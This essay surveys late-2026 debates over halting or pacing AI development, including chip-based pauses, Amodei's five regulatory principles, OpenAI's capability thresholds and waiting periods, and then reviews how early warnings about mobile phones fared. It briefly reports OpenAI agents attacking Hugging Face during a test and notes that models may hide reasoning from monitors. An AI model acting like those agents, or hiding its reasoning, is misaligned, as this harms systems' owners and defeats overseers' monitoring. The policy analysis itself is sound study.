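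Kapoor and Narayanan expect such powers to outlast their purpose, because AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. They acknowledge that society has sometimes accepted such powers, as when terrorists' use of dynamite helped bring about more FBI surveillance.

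Much of their criticism concerns nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They fear that the few companies allowed to build it would gain too much power, and that only those companies' researchers could study its safety. These objections apply less directly to a halt, which would stop those companies too, but the objection about enforcement applies in full.

The best reply is that AI does have a physical bottleneck, which is chips. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year pause built into the hardware, as two of them explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, inspectors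 could concentrate on them and largely ignore the public.

This would avoid a lot of surveillance, but not all of the danger. Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the proposal, mentions that manufacturers could design the chips to run only approved models. Whoever approved the models would decide which AI everyone else could use, which is very close to the power Kapoor and Narayanan fear. Governments would also have to deal with the training chips already in data centres.

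Letting development proceed might concentrate power too. Christiano thinks there is a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year. If that estimate is even roughly right, the company or state that controlled such a system would threaten liberty more than a chip inspector would. The argument about state power is strongest if AI turns out to be a normal technology, so it can't be used as evidence that AI is one.

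Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of halting AI development. This would include helping hospitals and power grid operators find their own security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic biological materials more carefully. Most supporters of a halt could agree to all of this. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little of it so far and that the transition to AI won't be smooth by default.

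### People who accept the danger

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts a moderate risk of extinction but still opposes a halt, because it considers never building superintelligence worse. It argues that rapid progress depends on enormous investment, which depends on confidence, and that a pause would frighten investors away. The result would probably be an "AI winter", a long period with little money and little progress, from which the field would struggle to recover.

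In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) calls the fear of a permanent halt bizarre. She compares it to a man on fire who refuses to let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. She is probably right that a halt wouldn't last forever, though a planned pause of two years could easily become ten if the money and the engineers had gone elsewhere. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how large one thinks the risk of extinction is, and wolajacy has already granted that it isn't small.

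According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Scott Alexander supports a worldwide pause but doesn't want the more careful companies or countries to stop alone. He thinks a worldwide pause probably won't happen, and that without one, the world will need people who care about alignment inside the companies still building AI. If those people resign or their employers stop, the remaining developers will be the ones who worry least.

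Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company could pause conditionally. It would announce the pause, move its staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resume training if no other company paused. If the attempt failed, the company would lose some of its lead but keep its place in the field. A company with rivals a few months behind, in China or nearby, couldn't wait very long to see whether they would pause too.

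## The case for slowing down at set checkpoints

Some people want companies to keep building more capable AI models but to pass a checkpoint, such as an outside inspection or a compulsory wait, before each advance. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI hold versions of this view. They know the technology well, but their companies stand to gain or lose a great deal from the rules they propose.

### Why Amodei would slow down but not stop

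In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because of the acceleration he had noticed since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. The attack did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

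He would use the extra time to study current models, because he thinks researchers can learn far more from them than they could from the models of 2023. He thinks even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

In November, Amodei called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He expects the benefits to include cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, examine them and hold them back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. He therefore thinks developers can make *p* in the earlier inequality very small without giving up the benefits.

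The point about authoritarian states is a good objection to a halt by the United States alone, but a weak objection if China halted too. Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to state whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. He also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks companies can build AI safely, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. This missing explanation is the weakest part of Amodei's case, especially since Anthropic's head of alignment science says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

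WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He hopes to gain one or two years, but the United States could not slow down by that much and keep its lead unless China slowed down too. His plan includes talks with China and continued export controls. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, which would depend even more on an international agreement.

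### Five principles for a law

Amodei's September plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries and their companies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its rivals. In November he outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

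1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a model that presents an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as supervisors do in some banks.
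4. Companies wait for a fixed period before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks the training or deployment of models that reach them without matching improvements in safety and security.

The rules on training and internal use are important because they cover harm that can happen before a company releases a product. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered the attack.

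The fifth principle comes closest to a halt. If the agency set requirements that nobody could meet, development would stop at the threshold, but low requirements would barely affect companies. Two people could therefore both support "pacing" and expect quite different results.

Mowshowitz agrees with the first three principles but doubts they have enough force. A company that wanted to mislead the government could write a risk report that met the letter of the law. Companies that have already let evaluators in have not given them an employee's full access, he writes, partly to protect trade secrets.

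Amodei's essay links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to a letter of that name from July 2026. The letter asked for the means to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, so people could support it while disagreeing about when to use those means. Embedded evaluators would be one such means, because they could confirm that a company had kept its promise. Governments may also have to change or clarify the law, since Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult. These preparations take time, which is a good reason to begin before anyone is sure a slowdown is necessary.

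### How a waiting period would work

For years, AI companies have used models to write code that filters data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. Amodei wants a line between such routine uses and full recursive self-improvement. He thinks AI can't yet improve itself in this way but may be able to soon, and he calls it dangerous for any company to attempt.

Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially. During the wait, a company could not use its new model to make future models more capable, and people would have time to study it. He compares the wait to a control rod, which operators lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction.

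A simple calculation shows what such a wait could do. Suppose research with the new model would go *r* times as fast as research with the old one. During a wait of *w* days, researchers carry on with the old model and finish work that would have taken *w*/*r* days with the new one. The wait therefore costs them

*w* × (1 − 1/*r*) days.

If the wait is 75 days and the new model would make research one and a half times as fast, the company loses 25 days. If the model would make research ten times as fast, the company loses about 68. The wait therefore has little effect while AI helps only slightly, and its effect grows as self-improvement threatens to run away. It would also allow fewer than five rounds of self-improvement a year, however quickly a model could design its successor, though it would not limit the size of each improvement.

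A company could get around the rule by making many small improvements and claiming that none of them was significant. It could also describe its work as safety research, which Anthropic exempts from its own waiting period. Much research on making a model more reliable or easier to direct also makes it more useful, so evaluators would often have to judge borderline cases.

The best evidence that AI already speeds up its own development comes from METR, which spent August to October inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article critical of Amodei, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI probably caused around 80% of the speed-up. It adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which makes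 the estimate hard for others to check.

### OpenAI's two principles

OpenAI published a statement on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It is less detailed about law than the essay but goes further in one respect. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes the statement's two principles. The first would limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, with the limit rising over time. The second would require developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

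The second principle is much the same as Amodei's fifth. The first is more unusual. OpenAI argues that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. If people can't follow a system's reasoning, they can't tell whether to accept its advice, and they may come to accept it automatically. Altman says the limit could rise as people become more confident in safety measures and more capable themselves.

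OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor a model. It proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to place the thresholds. Developers can sometimes monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works, but Brockman has warned that more advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it down. A threshold based on monitoring would therefore apply to a problem that developers already face.

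As Tech Trenches points out, the statement doesn't quantify any threshold, set a timetable or name a body to enforce it. The idea isn't new. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested in May 2023 that the world might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. OpenAI went on building more powerful models without such an agreement. The idea may still be a good one, but this is a reason to look at what companies do as well as what they propose.

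### What companies did, and what continued

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Brockman said it had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to free engineers for security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company cited the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Halting a planned release is more convincing than publishing an essay, because OpenAI wanted to sell the model.

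Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and says it will wait longer if its safety and security work is not ready. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. The delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to improve future models, a much shorter wait than the one Amodei wants Congress to impose.

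Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November. Google released four new models between mid-October and mid-November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models despite the calls to slow down. Selling a finished model doesn't contradict pacing as Amodei defines it, but the revenue helps pay for the next one.

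Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and might have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone would probably expose it. Somewhat better evidence comes from Anthropic's October prospectus, which had disclosed a delay of more than a month. Since a false statement there carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay.

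### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay AI development. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is probably longer because more waits would have built up by then. A 14-day wait would postpone these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement.

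The six-week delay in pretraining gains far less time, only the two to three days mentioned earlier, even though the next model may well appear six weeks late. Lifland points out that Anthropic has not stopped its research and development. Its researchers can keep testing ideas with the help of existing models, and the training run in January can use whatever they have learned. The delay also happens only once, while a waiting period applies again with each new model.

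Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He measures the delay against Anthropic's lead, while Lifland measures it against the time left before AI becomes dangerous. Both can be right, in which case Anthropic has made a considerable commercial sacrifice for very little extra time. But the estimate doesn't cover the delay's other purpose, which was to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Fixing a serious security flaw could be worth much more than three days.

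All these figures are uncertain. Lifland describes the estimates for the longer waiting period as medians of wide distributions. The model also assumes that the 60 to 90 day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. He rightly calls this assumption generous, since at the end of November Amodei's speed limit had no bill text or sponsor. The results must also depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research, which nobody can measure well even inside one company, as METR's range of 1.3 to 3 shows. Small estimates suit the AI Futures Project's argument for a halt, though it also supports waiting periods and would make them longer.

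### Too weak, or too convenient

Supporters of a halt object that checkpoints would still let companies build the dangerous systems. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, as saying that nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Sanders says that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not ease off the accelerator. The comparison is fair if the danger is close and nothing researchers learn on the way reduces it, but Amodei believes they can learn a lot from each new model.

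Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue more specifically that scientists don't know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become, so an agency that judged models one by one would often be guessing. Companies could then continue dangerous work with official approval. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research, because he doesn't think safety tests are good enough to set the pace. Amodei prefers thresholds, which have the advantage of letting companies do research that makes models safer or cheaper to run. The tests would have to improve a great deal before thresholds could depend on them, though the waiting period relies on them less.

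RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's decision to keep building. If AI had an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic developed it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival did, Anthropic would make matters worse by dropping out. The percentages are illustrative, and every company can make the same argument about its competitors. The argument also applies only to stopping alone, not to a halt that covers every company.

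Other critics think the rules would protect the companies that are already ahead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that rules for laboratories with large legal teams let those incumbents write them and shut out everyone else. Tech Trenches adds that a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for the same tests and evaluators with a fraction of the money.

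In his November essay, Amodei denies any intent to hamper smaller companies and says the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, disputes this and claims that sample legislation from Anthropic defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. It puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much, while California and New York set their limits at 10²⁶. A threshold of 10²⁵ would fit Amodei's description badly, but legislators could easily raise it. The waiting period might even help smaller companies. If the law followed Anthropic's rule and covered only models that advance the frontier, the leader would have to wait while its rivals caught up.

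Anthropic's commercial interest is large and hard to separate from its argument. It raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, so investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster. It is hard to infer much else about the essay from the rise, because funds that track the MSCI share indexes also had to buy the stock that day.

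Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported did none of what Amodei now proposes. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state laws. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei now says federal law should mainly set a minimum and states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei has promised to make a law based on his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock still expects Anthropic to oppose strong legislation, and suggests writing the bill Amodei describes and asking the company whether it would support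 it.

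## What the early warnings about mobile phones got right and wrong

People warned about several dangers from mobile phones, and those warnings differed greatly in accuracy, so it is a mistake to argue from them as if they were a single false alarm. The fear of brain cancer was probably mistaken. The fear of car crashes was right, and researchers had evidence for it before anyone could buy a handheld phone. Hardly anyone foresaw today's worry about children's attention and mental health in its present form.

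### Brain cancer

The fear of cancer reached a large American audience in January 1993, when David Reynard, a widower from Florida, appeared on *Larry King Live*. He said that a mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumour, and that it lay close to where she had held the phone. Phone companies' shares fell. But his evidence was a single case, and among millions of phone users, some will by chance develop a tumour on the side where they hold the phone. A court dismissed his lawsuit in 1995 for lack of scientific support.

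Physics also gave some reason to doubt the warnings about cancer. Phones emit radio waves, which, unlike X-rays, are too weak to break the bonds in DNA, according to Pappas in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*. Their known effect is to warm tissue slightly. This made cancer unlikely but didn't rule it out, since radio waves might have acted in some undiscovered way.

In 2000 a British expert group led by Sir William Stewart concluded that the evidence did not point to harm at exposures below official limits, but had too many gaps for anyone to call phones completely safe. The Stewart Report advised discouraging children from making non-essential calls and recommended more research. The government and the phone industry then jointly supported a research programme. According to Imperial College London's *Longer mobile phone use does not increase the risk of brain tumours*,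 this programme was the first funder of the British part of COSMOS, a large study that follows phone users over time.

Before COSMOS, most researchers started with people who were already ill and looked back at their phone use. *Brain tumour risk in relation to mobile telephone use* (Interphone Study Group, 2010) compared the past calls of 2,708 people with glioma (a type of brain cancer) and 2,409 with meningioma (a usually benign tumour) with those of similar people who had neither, across 13 countries. Regular users had somewhat lower odds of glioma than other people, probably because healthy people who didn't use phones were less willing to take part. But the tenth of users with the most call time, at least 1,640 hours in total, had 40% higher odds of glioma.

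The excess was larger on the side of the head where patients said they held the phone. One would expect this if radiation were responsible, but also if patients looking for an explanation remembered their calls differently. *Ecological Analysis of Spatiotemporal Patterns in Brain Tumor Incidence* correctly points out that random errors of memory tend to hide a real risk rather than create a false one, but patients' errors may not be random.

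Interphone's result was one reason for the best-known official warning. In May 2011, 30 scientists from 14 countries met at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO). According to *International and National Expert Group Evaluations*, they judged the animal evidence "limited" and the evidence for any biological mechanism "weak", and classed radio waves as a possible carcinogen (group 2B). The classification is based on how good the evidence is, not how large the risk would be, and IARC has also put pickled vegetables in group 2B.

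A few studies found a stronger link between phones and tumours than Interphone did. Lennart Hardell's group in Sweden repeatedly reported that tumours became more common with longer use, and "Ecological Analysis" calls these results strong evidence. Acoustic neuroma, a benign tumour of the nerve that connects the ear to the brain, is a useful test because the nerve lies close to the phone. *Mobile phone use and risk for intracranial tumors* compares the studies using odds ratios, where 1 means that patients and healthy people had used phones equally. Hardell's group found a ratio of 1.6, from 316 patients. A German study found 0.67, a later Swedish study by another group found 1.18, and Interphone's researchers in five northern European countries found 0.9, from 678 patients. But that last study, *Mobile phone use and risk of acoustic neuroma* (Schoemaker and colleagues, 2005), also found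 a ratio of 1.8 for tumours on the phone side after ten years or more, so the question was still open in 2005.

COSMOS questioned people about their phone use before they fell ill, so illness could not affect what they remembered. Feychting, Schüz and colleagues (2024), in *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk*, report on 264,574 adults who joined in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain between 2007 and 2012. Participants described their phone use since 1985. Phone companies supplied three months of call records for some of them, which the researchers used to correct everyone's estimates. The researchers then used cancer registers to identify who developed a tumour over a median of about seven years.

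COSMOS recorded 149 gliomas, 89 meningiomas and 29 acoustic neuromas. The rate of glioma did not rise with time spent on calls. The rate ratio for each extra 100 hours was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.02. People who had used phones for over 15 years had 0.97 times the rate of newer users. Among the heaviest tenth of callers the ratio was 1.07, but with only 20 cases the interval ran from 0.62 to 1.86. COSMOS is good evidence against a large risk, but it can't by itself exclude the 40% increase that Interphone found in the heaviest users. Joel Moskowitz and colleagues called the study methodologically flawed in a published letter, and Feychting and colleagues published replies.

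If phones caused many brain tumours, national rates should have climbed as billions of people bought them. The Daily Beast's *RFK Jr.’s Health Department Secretly Scrubs Its Own Science* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to state on its website that there had been "no widespread rise" in such cancers in 30 years, and that American rates had fallen for about 15 years. A small effect, or one confined to very heavy users, might not show up in national figures.

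The WHO later commissioned 12 reviews of the evidence. The first on human cancer, led by Ken Karipidis of Australia's radiation protection agency in 2024, drew on 63 papers and found no link between phones and brain tumours, even after long or heavy use. His team's second review found no link with leukaemia, lymphoma, thyroid cancer or mouth cancer, according to ARPANSA's *New study adds to evidence* (2025). Children were a particular concern of the Stewart Report. MOBI-Kids, a study of young people in 14 countries, found no link either, according to ARPANSA's *No evidence of brain tumour from mobile phone use in Japanese children*.

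Some scientists reject these reviews. *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025) argues that they left out relevant studies and combined too few of the rest, so they "cannot be used as proof of safety". That is true in a limited sense, because no study can prove that a risk is zero. Microwave News' *Decoding New WHO–ICNIRP Cancer Review* (2024) objects that many of the reviewers have close ties to ICNIRP, the body that recommends exposure limits. Such ties are a reason to read the reviewers' methods carefully, but they don't affect the data in the cancer registers.

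### The dispute about rats

The best remaining evidence for the warning comes from animals. Mevissen, Ducray and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 studies for the WHO in *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*. They had "high" certainty that radio waves increased gliomas and a rare heart tumour, malignant schwannoma, in male rats. They also cautioned that applying such results to people is particularly complex.

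Their conclusion relied heavily on a large American study from the National Toxicology Program (NTP), which exposed rats' whole bodies to very strong radio waves. Germany's radiation protection office (BfS) objected in its *Spotlight on "Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer"* (2025) that the reviewers counted a harmful effect whenever at least one study found one, regardless of the other studies' results. This raises the risk of false alarms. If researchers run 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%.

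A group at BfS then combined the comparable studies statistically, which Mevissen's team had declined to do. ARPANSA's *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026) reports the results. The odds ratio for glioma was 3.3, with an interval from 0.46 to 23.84, so the true effect could be protective or very large. For the heart tumour it was 9.11, with an interval from 1.51 to 54.84, so there was still an increase, but its size was very uncertain. The group lowered the certainty rating from high to low. Mevissen's team conceded many smaller errors but maintained that different strains of rat shouldn't be combined in one calculation. In an earlier reply to critics, *Methodologically solid and analytically rigorous*, they also denied ignoring the rest of the evidence.

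Scientists in Korea and Japan have since repeated part of the American experiment. Each team exposed 70 male rats for over 18 hours a day for two years, at 50 times the whole-body limit for the Australian public, and compared them with 140 unexposed rats. ARPANSA's *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026) reports no significant increase in tumours in either country. It adds that at least half of the exposed male rats in the American study survived to the end, compared with 28% of the unexposed ones, and rats that live longer have more time to develop tumours. But glioma is rare in rats, and groups of 70 could miss a small increase. Microwave News' *NTP Lite* (2026) says the new studies have already drawn much criticism.

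Governments still act on the fear. A 2025 strategy report from President Trump's health commission urged officials to address radiation from phones, and in January 2026 the FDA took down its reassuring pages while the health department began a new study, as Fox News' *Cellphone health risks are focus of new government study* reports. Etzel's *RFK Jr. takes step toward renewed electromagnetic radiation rules* (2026) says that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., asked the public for information on 17 September. The request invited stories from people who think wireless devices have harmed them. Kenneth Foster, a bioengineer, told Pappas that a systematic review of the evidence would be very different.

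The European Union has adopted a more practical change, which will require manufacturers to test phones touching the body instead of 5 millimetres away from March 2028, according to The Defender's *Europe to Require Big Change in How Cellphones Are Tested for Radiation*. The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, a campaign group that Kennedy once led, so its enthusiasm is to be expected. The rule makes sense even if phones are harmless, because people carry them against their skin and a test should match how they use them.

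### Driving

The warning about driving began with an experiment published 14 years before Motorola sold the first handheld mobile phone. In *Interference between Concurrent Tasks of Driving and Telephoning* (Brown, Tickner and Simmonds, 1969), 24 men drove round a test track and decided whether their car would fit through gaps while they answered questions by telephone. The calls made them worse at judging the gaps, because people find it hard to do two demanding things at once, and that is still true.

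Data from real crashes later confirmed the warning. In *Association between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions*, Donald Redelmeier and Robert Tibshirani (1997) studied 699 drivers in Toronto who owned a mobile phone and had been in a crash. They used billing records to compare each driver's calls just before the crash with the same driver's calls at the same time on an earlier day, which removed most of the effect of differences between careful and reckless people. The risk of a crash was about four times as high during or shortly after a call. Hands-free phones appeared no safer than hand-held ones. Phones were also useful after a crash, when 39% of the drivers used them to call for help.

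*Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus et al., 2016) later gave more detail by filming more than 3,500 American drivers in their own cars. Using a handheld phone multiplied the odds of a crash by about 3.6, but dialling was much more dangerous than talking, with texting in between.

The fourfold risk of a crash during a call did not quadruple road deaths, because drivers spend only part of their time on the phone and because cars and roads became safer. American road deaths fell from about 42,000 in 1997 to about 32,000 in 2011, while mobile phones became almost universal. The US road safety agency counted roughly 400 deaths in 2022 in crashes where a driver was using a phone. This is probably an undercount, since police often can't tell what a driver was doing.

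Legislators responded by restricting phone use while driving, but left phones on sale. New York banned handheld calls by drivers in 2001, Britain followed in 2003, and more than half of the American states now have such a ban. The bans have had modest results. The insurer-funded Highway Loss Data Institute found no drop in collision claims after early bans. *Bans on Cellphone Use While Driving and Traffic Fatalities in the United States* (Zhu et al., 2021) found about 7% fewer driver deaths where a state banned handheld use entirely, but no clear benefit from bans on texting alone. This may be partly because drivers can hide texting more easily than a call.

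### Attention and mental health

People worried very early that portable phones would interrupt them. *What If We All Had Pocket Telephones* (2022) reproduces a 1919 newspaper cartoon by W. K. Haselden in which pocket phones ring at awkward moments. In Open Magazine's *The Morality of the Mobile Phone*, a writer who studied the subject around 2000 recalls that many cultural analysts feared mobiles would wear away human autonomy. She now finds these fears almost laughable, since the phones weren't online then.

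Neither warning described today's concern that social media and endless video on smartphones make adolescents anxious, distracted and short of sleep. Haselden foresaw the ringing but not a phone that could also be silenced, send text messages or run programs. The Stewart Report advised parents to limit children's phone use, but because of radiation. Parents who followed this advice may have helped their children in ways unrelated to radiation.

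Researchers disagree about how much harm smartphones do. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) found, using surveys of 355,358 adolescents, that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. That share is very small, but an average over all technology and all adolescents could hide serious harm to some of them. Surveys taken at one moment also can't show whether teenagers' phone use causes unhappiness or results from it.

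Better evidence of harm comes from studies that separate cause from effect. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) could compare students who had it with students who didn't yet. Its arrival worsened students' reported mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job does. This happened mostly before the iPhone, on computers, which suggests that the service did the damage rather than the phone. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones* (Castelo and colleagues, 2025) tested the phone more directly by having 467 adults block its internet connection for two weeks. Their attention, mental health and well-being improved. The study included no children, and the size of the effect is uncertain because the participants knew what they were giving up and many didn't keep to the block.

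School phone bans have had mixed results. *Ill Communication* (Beland and Murphy, 2016) found that test scores rose slightly after schools in four English cities banned phones, mostly among the weakest pupils, but a later study in Sweden found no such gain. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) found more suspensions in the first year of a Florida district's ban and slightly better scores in the second. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (Goodyear et al., 2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools and found that well-being was no better at schools with strict rules. Pupils at the strict schools used their phones less during lessons and breaks but not much less over the whole day.

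Australia went further in December 2025 and barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. Companies closed about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. This shows that a government can impose an age limit on a product already in wide use, but not how many children opened new accounts or felt better after losing their old ones.

Critics of early warnings are right that someone listing the dangers of mobile phones in the 1980s would have missed the one that now worries parents most. But this is a poor reason for calm about new technologies, because it shows that, although some predicted harms may never occur, others can occur without warning.

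### What a stop would have cost

The United States held up mobile phones for years for reasons unrelated to safety. Engineers at the telephone company AT&T described a cellular network in 1947. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates radio frequencies, spent much of the 1970s deciding who should get them and whether one company could dominate the service. Commercial service began in Chicago in October 1983, after Japan and the Nordic countries had started theirs.

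*Estimate of the Loss to the United States Caused by the FCC's Delay in Licensing Cellular Telecommunications* (Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley, 1991) put the cost at about $86 billion in 1990 prices, or roughly $340 for every American. *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Jerry Hausman, 1997) estimated that consumers lost tens of billions of dollars for each year of delay. The loss was large, but the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Hausman's method calculates how much customers would have paid beyond the actual price, which requires guessing how the most eager customers would have behaved at prices nobody charged. Phones in the 1970s would also have been heavier and more expensive than those of the 1990s.

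This episode complicates the argument from phones because it shows that a government could hold back a technology people wanted, at least in its own country, and that the technology recovered quickly once officials allowed it. It also shows that a delay can be very expensive without anyone noticing at the time, because people don't miss a service they have never had.

Poor countries had more to lose from a later stop. In *The Digital Provide*, Robert Jensen (2007) followed fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala as phone coverage spread along the coast between 1997 and 2001. Before phones, fishermen usually landed their catch at their home beach, which might have more fish than buyers while another beach ran short. With phones, they could call ahead from the boat. Prices at different beaches converged, and the waste of unsold fish, previously 5% to 8% of the catch, almost disappeared. Fishermen's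 profits rose by 8% and consumers paid 4% less.

Janaki Srinivasan and Jenna Burrell revisited the area for *Revisiting the Fishers of Kerala, India* (2013) and found that this account left things out. Many fishermen owe money to the agents who auction their catch, so they aren't free to sell wherever the price is best. This criticism does more to limit how far one can generalise from Jensen's result than to overturn the measured change in prices.

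In Kenya the important service was M-Pesa, which since 2007 has let people send money by phone without a bank account. *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) compared places where many M-Pesa agents opened with places where few did, and estimated that the service had lifted 194,000 households, 2% of the country's total, out of poverty. *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, 2019) replies that the study neglects failed businesses, growing debt and the profits that leave local communities. These problems are real, and the national estimate relies on a lot of extrapolation. Still, a cheap way to send money to relatives in trouble is clearly useful, and nobody in 1985 would have listed it among the benefits of the car phone.

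### Where someone could have stopped

What could a careful person have justified stopping, using only what people knew at the time?

In 1985 the United States had about 340,000 mobile subscribers. Motorola's 1983 handset was too big for an ordinary pocket, and most mobile phones were fixed in cars. Nobody had good evidence that they caused cancer, but the 1969 experiment justified telling people not to make calls while driving, or at least running larger trials before selling phones for use at the wheel. Even this narrow rule would have annoyed most customers, since they mainly used their phones while driving. The experiment would not have justified a halt to mobile phones, because a passenger or a parked driver could use one safely.

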